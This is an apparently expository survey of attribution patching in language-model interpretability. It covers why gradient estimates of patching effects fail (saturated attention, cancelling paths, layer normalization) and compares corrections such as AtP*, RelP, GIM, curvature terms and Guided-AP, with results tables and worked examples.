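$$-w\,\ell'(w) + \tfrac{1}{2} w^2\,\ell''(w)$$

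LeCun and colleagues kept only the second term. This suits the weights of a trained network, because training stops near a minimum of the loss, where the slope is close to zero. If the loss is $(w - 2)^2$ and training has reached $w = 2$, the first term is 0, but deleting the weight raises the loss by 4, which matches the second term, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 2 = 4$.

Molchanov and colleagues later kept only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion and applied it to activations instead of weights. Training adjusts the weights until their gradients are zero on average, but the gradient for an activation can still be large on a particular input, so the first-order term is still informative for activations. Persand and colleagues compared 396 ways of choosing what to delete from small image classifiers. The best one varied by network, but second-order estimates based on activations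 were very effective.

Taylor estimates suit pruning better than patching, because pruning targets units with small effects and the network can be retrained after a mistake. Patching is used to find the components of a language model with the largest effects. These often involve large changes in activation, where a first-order estimate is least accurate.

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with a large effect but a small estimate, and found many among the queries and keys of attention heads. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can read from. The dot product of the query and a key is the attention score for that key's position. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the sum of the positions' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

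If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of its score, and the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the score for "Jessica" is higher by 5. The attention weight on "Jessica" is then 0.993, and its slope is 0.0066. If the patch lowers the score by 10, the head switches to the other word and the weight on "Jessica" falls to 0.007, a change of −0.987. Attribution patching, which relies on the gradient, predicts a change of only −0.066.

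To fix this, they compute this step exactly. They combine the patched queries with the original keys, and the patched keys with the original queries, and recompute the attention weights each time. They then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. In the example, this uses the true change of −0.987, so the remaining error comes only from the layers after the softmax. The correction for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

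The same idea affects how one should define a neuron's activation. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, but the gradient estimate is more accurate after it because there is one fewer nonlinear step to approximate. If a ReLU neuron's weighted sum changes from 2 to −3, a gradient taken before the ReLU predicts that the neuron's output falls by 5, when it actually falls from 2 to 0. An estimate made after the ReLU uses the correct change of 2. Such local corrections cannot remove errors from the rest of the network, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found to be the main source of error.

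### Paths that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, because the residual stream carries its result to the end, and indirectly, because later layers use the result as input. If these effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, a modest error in the gradient's estimate of one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it predicts a total of $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value.

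Kramár and colleagues deal with this using a method called GradDrop, which computes the gradient several times, each time blocking the paths through one layer. It averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates and rescales the average slightly, because blocking the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

Suppose the model has 21 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other 19 leaves 0.01. GradDrop gives $(1.00 + 19 \times 0.01)/20 \approx 0.06$, which is still too low but is six times the original estimate. Whether the component stands out depends on the estimates for the other components.

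The method requires one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if intermediate results are reused. It improved the estimates most for three neurons in a 12-billion-parameter model. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is what cancellation between direct and indirect effects would produce. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have another cause, such as cancellation between two indirect paths.

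### How many important components the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues propose attribution patching as a filter. They rank the components by estimated effect and then patch them one at a time from the top, which exposes any component whose effect the gradient overestimated. They compare methods by the number of runs needed to find all the truly important components. By this measure, attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random sets of components together and searching block by block. The two corrections, which they combine under the name AtP\*, improved it further.

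The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For attention heads, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. Finding 90% of the important components took much less computation than finding all of them, so the gradient badly underestimates only a small minority of components. The estimates were only somewhat less effective for a pair of unrelated text fragments, which differ by far more than one name.

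Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many prompt pairs reduced the benefit of GradDrop. In that case, the AtP* paper recommends plain attribution patching for neurons.

These experiments tested how well gradients rank components. They don't show how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones. The components were also small, either single neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of single attention heads. Kramár and colleagues were less confident about whole layers, where a patch changes more of the network at once.

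### Whole layers and the residual stream

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) measured the gap for these larger components by correlating the estimates with the true effects of patching the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. They built 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in which the two names trade places and used the difference between the two names' logits as the score. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation and needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass.

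In each cell below, the first number is the correlation for attribution patching and the second is the correlation for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
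| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

Attribution patching was accurate for attention outputs in six of the eight models but poor for the residual stream in all of them. For MLP outputs, it did well only in Gemma2-2B. RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in every case except the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small.

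Nanda attributes the failure in the residual stream to the size of its activations and to layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each part of a layer uses it. The approximation is also poor for the first MLP of GPT-2 Small. This MLP works like an extension of the word embedding, so changing a name changes its output a lot.

These results are compatible with those of Kramár and colleagues, even for Pythia-410M, which both groups tested. Kramár and colleagues checked whether important single neurons appear near the top of a ranking. The correlation of 0.501 for the MLP outputs concerns the effect of patching all the neurons in a layer together, which takes a longer step than patching one neuron and brings in interactions among them.

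In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations with the true effects are between 0.549 and 0.622, so its estimates account for only 30% to 39% of the variance in those effects. RelP did far better on the smaller Qwen2 model, so size may be the reason, but a single comparison on one task is not enough to establish this.

### Why RelP differs from the gradient

In a plain ReLU network, RelP would give exactly the same results as attribution patching, because ε-LRP and Gradient × Input are equivalent there. Transformers contain layer normalization, smooth activation functions and units whose outputs are multiplied together, each of which violates the conditions for this equivalence.

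RelP uses ordinary backpropagation but treats certain quantities as constants. In layer normalization, it treats the divisor as a constant. A simplified version that divides a two-number vector by its length shows the effect. Suppose a patch changes the residual stream from $(3, 4)$ to $(-4, 3)$. Both vectors have length 5, so the normalized vector changes from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(-0.8, 0.6)$.

| Normalized value | True change | Gradient | Divisor held constant |
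|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.4 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Second | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The gradient estimate has the wrong sign for the second value because it extrapolates the length's initial rate of change over the whole step, whereas the length first falls and then returns to 5. Holding the divisor constant gives the exact answer whenever the two activations have the same length. Kramár and colleagues expect the lengths to be similar on average when patching large components, even if the directions differ. They mention the constant divisor as a promising variant for the residual stream.

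The constant divisor can also make the estimate worse. If the patch only doubles the vector, from $(3, 4)$ to $(6, 8)$, the normalized vector does not change, and the gradient correctly predicts zero. With a constant divisor, the predicted changes are 0.6 and 0.8.

For activation functions such as GELU, RelP uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. If a patch moves a GELU's input from −1 to 1, its output rises by exactly 1. The slope at −1 predicts a fall of 0.17, while the ratio predicts a rise of 0.32. The ratio's prediction has the right sign but is far too small, because the ratio is the average slope between the original input and zero, not between the original and patched inputs. DeepLIFT's ratio uses both runs, so it would give the exact change for this one unit.

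Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, although LRP has one that treats the attention weights as constants. The improvements in the table therefore come from the rules for normalization and activation functions and, in the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, from a rule for units that multiply each other. The researchers think a better treatment of attention might improve the results for attention outputs, where RelP gained least.

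They also used RelP to find circuits in Pythia-70M that match a verb to a singular or plural subject. A circuit is a small set of components that together perform a task. To test each circuit, they kept its components active, replaced all the others with their average activations and measured how much of the model's performance remained. RelP's circuits did about as well as those found by Integrated Gradients with 10 points, and RelP needed only one backward pass.

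### Attention that repairs itself

A circuit test disables many components at once, so selecting components by their individual patching effects can pick the wrong ones, even if those effects are exact. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show that the softmax in attention creates redundancy that can cause this error. Suppose a head has attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If we suppress one of the first two scores, the softmax moves its weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output falls only if we suppress both scores.

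The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let $s_k$ be the attention weight on position $k$, and let $g_k$ be the slope of the output with respect to that weight. Raising the score $a_j$ raises $s_j$ at the rate $s_j(1 - s_j)$ and lowers every other $s_k$ at the rate $s_j s_k$. The weights add up to 1, so the slope with respect to the score simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

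If all positions with substantial weight contribute equally to the output, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are zero for those positions, and the other positions have little weight. The sum is therefore close to zero, however important the positions with substantial weight are together.

Here the gradient and the single patch agree, as Gradient × Input and occlusion did for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and both miss the joint effect. With saturated attention, by contrast, the gradient mispredicts the effect of a single patch. Edin and colleagues found cases of this self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

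Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) is meant to estimate the joint effect. In the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax after dividing all scores by a temperature of 2, which spreads the attention weights more evenly. More positions then have substantial weight, and some of them contribute differently to the output, so the gradient no longer cancels.

For example, if the three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0, the head's output is 0.991. The table shows how much the output falls when the first two scores drop to zero.

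| Calculation | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| Both scores changed together (true joint effect) | 0.324 |
| Each score changed separately, effects added | 0.017 |
| Gradient | 0.036 |
| Gradient with a temperature of 2 | 0.119 |

The higher temperature more than triples the estimate, but the estimate is still well below the joint effect. Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 because it worked well for one model on two datasets; theory doesn't require that value.

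GIM also holds the divisor in layer normalization constant, and it halves the gradient wherever two quantities computed from the same activation are multiplied together. The paper's example is the product of $4X$ and $5X$, which equals $12 \times 15 = 180$ at $X = 3$. The gradient there is 120, so it predicts that setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by $120 \times 3 = 360$, which is twice the true amount, and halving the gradient corrects this.

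But halving the gradient is exact only when the baseline is zero. If a patch changes $X$ from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 120, and the halved one predicts 60. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is also too coarse because a single component may affect one factor more than the other.

On a public benchmark for finding circuits, GIM scored 2.13 on average, where higher is better. Attribution patching of connections scored 0.93, and its best version with Integrated Gradients scored 1.56. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the signs of the attributions, GIM did about as well as the Integrated Gradients version.

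GIM also did better than exact patching in two of the three cases where both have a score:

| Model and task | Exact patching of each connection | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple-choice questions | 0.85 | 2.47 |

Exact patching measures the effect of each single connection without error, so GIM's advantage cannot come from measuring those effects more accurately. The advantage is consistent with GIM's aim of estimating joint effects. A method can therefore improve circuit discovery while approximating activation patching less well, and a good benchmark score is not evidence that the method predicts single patches well.

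The softmax correction seems to account for only part of GIM's success. Edin and colleagues removed each modification in turn and tested how well the method identified important words. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model answering yes/no questions, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without the constant divisor, to 0.45 without the halving and only to 0.68 without the softmax correction. The softmax correction made a larger difference elsewhere. For example, when a Qwen model classified hate speech, removing the correction lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.50.

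### Contributions that are linear by construction

One can also change the model so that the gradient is exact, instead of correcting the gradient. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their values on the prompt under study (see the summary *Paper of the Day*).

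A unit's direct contribution to another unit is then the first unit's activation multiplied by a fixed number. As in any linear model, using the gradient and removing the unit give the same result. The contributions form an attribution graph, which traces the computation from the input tokens through the units to the output.

The contributions are exact for the frozen replacement, which can behave differently from the original model. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, another summary, the largest transcoder model predicts the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The graph for an individual prompt includes error nodes, which account for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce but don't explain it.

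Freezing the attention weights also removes every effect that comes from changing which positions a head attends to. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position with value 2 and a weight of 0.1 to a position with value −1, so that it outputs 1.7. If a patch to the query swaps the two weights, the output falls by 2.4 to −0.7. With the weights frozen, the patch has no effect and the output stays at 1.7. Edin and colleagues criticise an earlier version of LRP because it also treats attention weights as constants, which may discard crucial information. In the example with Michael and Jessica, a frozen graph can show what a head copies from "Jessica", but not why the head attends to "Jessica" rather than "Michael".

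Researchers therefore have to test the contributions on the original model. The software package described in PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* lets them set a unit to any value and observe how the model's output changes. This is also a perturbation, and it requires a separate forward pass for each unit or group of units they check.

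## Can the error be detected or corrected without running every perturbation?

A second derivative can indicate how far off a gradient estimate is, and a few exact measurements can correct many estimates at once. Correcting an estimate with the second derivative works well for small patches but can double the error for a large one. In the one study that timed both, the correction also took longer than patching the component.

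Attribution patching needs to be checked because it can be accurate on one model and wrong on a similar one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with activation patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between the two methods was 0.946. In the other model, π0.5, attribution patching predicted that one type of change would have the largest positive effect, but its true effect was negative. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) points out that the gradient contains no information about its own error over a full-sized patch.

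### Curvature as an estimate of the error

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed estimating the error from the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let $\delta = a' - a$ be the change that a patch makes to a component's activation, and let $H$ be the Hessian of the score with respect to that activation. Then

$$S(a + \delta) - S(a) = \delta \cdot \nabla_a S(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

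The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate, and the other two are its error. If the Hessian changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the patch, the last term satisfies $|\Phi(\delta)| \leq L_3 \|\delta\|^3 / 6$. Halving $\delta$ divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the last term by eight.

Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ by measuring the curvature at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound can fail because three points may miss where the curvature changes fastest.

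Computing the quadratic term doesn't require the full Hessian, which has a million entries for an activation of 1,000 numbers. The first backward pass gives the gradient, and its dot product with $\delta$ is the first-order estimate. A second backward pass differentiates this estimate to give the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. The quadratic term is half the dot product of $H\delta$ and $\delta$. On Pythia-410M, the whole calculation took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

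Dividing the quadratic term by the first-order estimate gives what Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\delta \cdot \nabla_a S(a)|}$$

If the score is far below 1, accounting for curvature at the starting point would hardly change the estimate. If the score is near 1, the omitted curvature term is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. For the earlier example of setting $x$ to zero in $\tanh(x)$, the score is 0.23 at $x = 0.5$, where the actual error is 0.18 times the estimate. At $x = 2$ the score is 1.93, which is high enough to indicate that the estimate is unreliable but understates the actual error of 5.8 times the estimate.

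The score can also miss an error completely, because it uses the curvature at only one point. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3)$ at $x = 4$, Gradient × Input was 8 and occlusion was 4, but the second derivative at the input is zero, so the reliability score is zero too. This is less of a problem for most current language models because they use smooth activation functions, but a smooth function can still bend sharply away from the input.

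### Patches that are too long for one correction

Adding the quadratic term to the estimate corrects it for curvature, but this helps only if the curvature at the starting point is typical of the whole patch. Suppose the score is $\tanh(a)$ and a patch moves $a$ from 0.8 to −3. The score falls by 1.66, and attribution patching predicts a fall of 2.12. With the quadratic term, the predicted fall becomes 7.49, because the term grows with the square of the distance while the function flattens out.

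The remedy is to divide the patch into $K$ equal parts and compute the slope and curvature afresh at the start of each part. With $a_k = a + \tfrac{k}{K}\delta$, the multi-step estimate is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[ \frac{1}{K}\,\delta \cdot \nabla_a S(a_k) + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta \right]$$

Each part has a cubic error of at most $L_3 \|\delta\|^3 / (6K^3)$, so the total error over the $K$ parts is at most $L_3 \|\delta\|^3 / (6K^2)$. Doubling $K$ divides this bound by four. In the example, using five parts gives a predicted fall of 1.72, close to the true 1.66.

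### How much error the corrections removed

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used three tasks. In addition to indirect-object identification, the models completed facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower stands, and did a task called Greater-Than, which asks for a later year to continue a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Zhang and Wang altered the indirect-object prompts by swapping names and the other prompts by replacing one token with a random one. The score was the log probability of the correct next token.

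The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of the true effects. Integrated Gradients here interpolates one head at a time between its original and patched activations.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
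| Indirect objects, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Indirect objects, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Indirect objects, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Greater-Than, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Greater-Than, Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
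| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

One correction lowered the error in every case except indirect objects on Pythia-410M, where the error more than doubled. Zhang and Wang attribute this failure to patches too large for a single Taylor step, as in the $\tanh$ example. Five steps brought the error back below that of attribution patching.

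The best result, a fall from 7.4% to 0.6% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, is also the most doubtful. According to a footnote, this task requires patching a single token that represents a two-digit number, but Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers. This is the stated reason that two entries in that row are missing, and it also casts doubt on the other two.

The corrections only slightly reduced the errors on factual completion, where the errors were largest. They worked much better for the typical head than for the five most important heads. Across all heads in Pythia-410M, one correction reduced the median relative error from 4.1% to 1.1%.

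Even an incomplete correction can help find circuits. One GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.765 on the indirect-object task, which ranks it 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404, about half the true value, and moved the head up to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32.

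Zhang and Wang also compared their correction with AtP\* and GIM on 20 prompts for Pythia-410M. The error for attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with one curvature correction. But they had to implement AtP\* themselves, and their description of GradDrop differs from the published method, which blocks the paths through one layer at a time, so the result may understate AtP\*'s accuracy. On the tasks in the table, GIM was usually less accurate than plain attribution patching, which is expected because GIM aims at joint effects.

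### The component or the rest of the network?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from nonlinearity downstream of the patched component, not from the component's own activation function. For attention heads this is true almost by definition, because they patch the head's output, so the patch only passes through nonlinearities downstream of the head.

For neurons, their measurements suggest the opposite. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it, although the true effect is the same at both points. The activation function therefore accounts for most of the error. Even in the last layer, where only a normalization and a linear map separate the neurons from the logits, attribution patching before the activation function had an error of 33%.

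Their argument rests on the activation function's second derivative, $f''(z)$. Its correlation with the curvature of the score was only 0.04, and the score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large. Using $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(z)\,\delta^2$ as a correction produced errors above 750%. But this expression estimates a change in the neuron's output, and it must be multiplied by the slope of the score with respect to that output to give a change in the score. If the neuron computes $z^2$ and the score is 10 times its output, $f''$ is 2 and the score's curvature is 20, even though everything after the neuron is linear. The comparison therefore shows that $f''$ alone cannot predict the error, but not that the activation function contributes little to it. A Hessian-vector product avoids the question because it includes the curvature from both the activation function and what follows it.

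The error also depends on the choice of score, because the softmax adds curvature. For the last-layer neurons, attribution patching had an error of 40.9% for the log probability and 33.3% for the raw logit. One correction reduced these errors to 15.4% and 9.4%.

### Finding the unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang checked 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M to see whether the reliability score could identify estimates with errors above 50%. They recommend treating a component as suspect if its score exceeds 0.3. Out of 1,000 components, this rule would flag about 400, of which roughly 144 would have an error above 50%. It would miss about 18 others with errors that large. The rule therefore catches most of the bad estimates, but nearly two thirds of its flags are false alarms.

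When a bad estimate was paired at random with a good one, the bad one had the higher score 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the components split into quarters by patch size, this figure rose above 97% in every quarter except the one with the smallest patches. Leaving out the components with the smallest true effects gave a similar result. So many of the score's mistakes involve components that matter little, whose relative error can be large simply because their true effect is close to zero.

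Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with attribution patching, marking those with high reliability scores, and correcting only these. They report that this achieves 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. That saving is misleading because the reliability score contains the quadratic term, so computing it for a component already provides everything needed for the one-step correction. Selecting components saves computation only if the marked ones are then treated with a method that requires more of it, such as the multi-step correction or an actual patch.

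### Why Integrated Gradients did not reach the exact effect

Integrated Gradients follows the same path as the patch, so its error should approach zero as the number of steps increases. Zhang and Wang accept this and call the method the accuracy ceiling. But in the error table, its error with ten steps was 32% to 64% on factual completion, which they do not explain.

The error probably doesn't come from using too few steps. For indirect objects on Pythia-410M, it was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) integrates gradients for small trained additions to a language model, and its estimates were stable after four steps. The multi-step correction approximates the same integral differently, and on factual completion its errors were within half a percentage point of those from Integrated Gradients. Because the two methods agree so closely,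 both are probably close to the integral, in which case the integral itself differs from the measured effect.

The multi-step results support the same conclusion. The error on Pythia-410M fell from 47.5% to about 18% and then stopped falling. If it had shrunk in proportion to $1/K^2$, five steps would have reduced it to 1.9%. Combining the estimates from 5, 10 and 20 steps lowered it only to 17.6%.

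One possible cause is that patching and Integrated Gradients measured changes in different runs. The paper's introduction describes patching as inserting a clean activation into a run on the altered prompt, but its description of Integrated Gradients goes from the clean to the altered activation while everything else stays clean. If the experiments also differed in this way, the errors would remain however many steps Integrated Gradients used, because a component can have different effects in the two runs. Another possible cause is numerical precision. The gradients used 32-bit numbers, but other parts of the calculation used lower precision, and a patching effect is a small difference between two larger numbers. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

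A later experiment suggests that the problem lies in the setup, not the method. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, applied Integrated Gradients to 256 neurons per layer of Gemma-2-9B and left the other estimates uncorrected. The total error was the same with four points as with eight. For indirect objects, it was 1.31% of the summed effects, compared with 1.29% when they measured the exact effects of about as many neurons. Integrated Gradients came close to the exact effects, as the theory requires.

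### Learning from a few exact measurements

Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang, who wrote the June paper, wrote this October 2026 paper with a third author. Their method, Guided-AP, uses actual patches instead of second derivatives. Each exact measurement shows the error in one gradient estimate, and can also improve the estimates for other components if their errors are similar.

On a single prompt, Guided-AP measures 256 neurons in each layer. It first measures a pilot sample of 64, drawn equally from eight groups that range from the smallest estimates to the largest. It then adds the median error in this sample, as a correction, to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The other 192 measurements go to the neurons with the largest estimates, so those estimates need no correction.

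Using the median rather than the mean is important because a few errors are very large. Suppose five unmeasured estimates are too low by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, a total error of 0.48. Adding the median, 0.02, to each estimate reduces the total error to 0.40. Adding the mean, 0.096, raises it to 0.61.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with using the same running time to measure exactly the effects with the largest estimates. The average error per neuron fell by the following percentages.

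| Model | Indirect objects | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The error was already small before correction. On Gemma-2-9B, attribution patching alone had a total error of 1.4% to 1.8% of the summed effects, and Guided-AP reduced it to about 1%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction therefore improves the estimated sizes of many small effects but hardly changes which neurons look most important.

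The pilot sample has to represent the unmeasured neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for indirect objects on Gemma-2-9B. A shared correction also needs errors that mostly have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign in only about half of the cases. Finally, the correction has to help more than using the pilot's 64 measurements to replace large estimates with exact values.

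Rounding could create a shared error of this kind. Each measured effect is the patched score minus the score of the same unpatched run, so a rounding error in the unpatched score shifts all the effects by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the model's final step in higher precision. When they scored the original corrections against these values, the improvement for indirect objects on Gemma-2-9B fell from 17% to 10%, but it was 16% when they also fitted the corrections to the more precise values. Rounding in the final step is therefore not the main cause of the shared error, but they did not check rounding in earlier layers.

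### Errors that recur across prompts

Researchers often want a component's average effect over many prompts of the same type. Averaging cancels most random error, but not error that recurs with the same sign. Zhang and colleagues used 1,600 exact measurements across 50 prompts to estimate this recurring error for individual attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then corrected the average gradient estimates for 100 new prompts by these amounts, without patching anything on those prompts.

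| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 75% lower | 79% lower |
| Subject–verb agreement | 19% lower (uncertain) | 25% lower (uncertain) |
| Indirect objects | 5% higher | 52% higher |

The correction worked very well for factual completion, although the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. For indirect objects, it made the averages worse, and much worse in Qwen2.5-7B.

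A correction reduces an average error only if it moves the estimate toward the true value and is less than twice as large as the error. If the estimate for a head is too low by 0.10 on average, adding 0.15 makes it too high by 0.05, which is a smaller error, but adding 0.25 makes it too high by 0.15, which is a larger one.

Guided-AP can make such a mistake because it measures the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. Suppose a head's estimates are 0.3 too low on the half of the prompts where they are large, and 0.1 too high on the rest. The estimates are 0.1 too low on average, but Guided-AP measures only the errors of 0.3. Adding 0.3 to every estimate makes them 0.2 too high on average, which doubles the size of the average error. Zhang and colleagues consider this selection bias a likely explanation for the failure on Qwen2.5-7B. Measuring heads on randomly chosen prompts would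 avoid the bias but provide less information about the largest effects.

They also used the size of past errors, but not their sign, to decide which heads to patch on each new prompt. With 16 patches per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, this method lowered the error for indirect objects by 12% on Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% on Qwen2.5-7B. On factual completion, it raised the error by about a fifth in both models, because ranking heads by their estimates already found the largest errors.

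The measurements are also worthwhile only when an analysis covers enough prompts. Correcting the averages, where it helped, became worthwhile after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Learning which heads to patch became worthwhile after between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts at the smallest budget. For analyses with fewer prompts, patching more components directly was better.

### What the corrections cost

Zhang and Wang present their correction as a faster alternative to Integrated Gradients. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so Integrated Gradients with ten steps per head takes 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. They estimate that this would take about 25 days on one GPU for one task, while their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours.

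Exact patching measures the effect of each single head directly, whereas Integrated Gradients approximates it. Patching takes one forward pass per head, or 1,024 in total, which is less than a tenth of the computation for Integrated Gradients.

Zhang and colleagues timed these methods on the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. The error is the total absolute error as a percentage of the summed effects.

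| Method | Indirect objects: error | Seconds | Facts: error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| One curvature correction, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
| Integrated Gradients with eight points, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147 | 1.76% | 147 |
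| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0 | 125 | 0 | 53 |

Patching every neuron in the layer took less time than applying the five-step correction to 256 of them. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B, a Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. Part of this difference arose because the software ran patches in batches of 16 but computed Hessian-vector products one at a time.

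Curvature corrections would take far less computation if one calculation could cover all components, as it does for attribution patching. According to Zhang and Wang, two backward passes per prompt are enough, because a single Hessian-vector product for all the patches together gives each component's correction. But this product also includes the cross-derivatives between components, which have no effect when only one component is patched. In the earlier example $S = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the first-order estimate of 6 for each variable is exact, but the joint calculation halves it to 3, the share that Integrated Gradients would assign.

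In a large model, these interactions can be much larger than the term the correction needs. For indirect objects in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined strength of a head's interactions with the other heads was typically 77 times its own curvature. Giving each patch a random sign and repeating the calculation makes the interactions cancel on average, but when they are this strong, a few repetitions leave a lot of noise.

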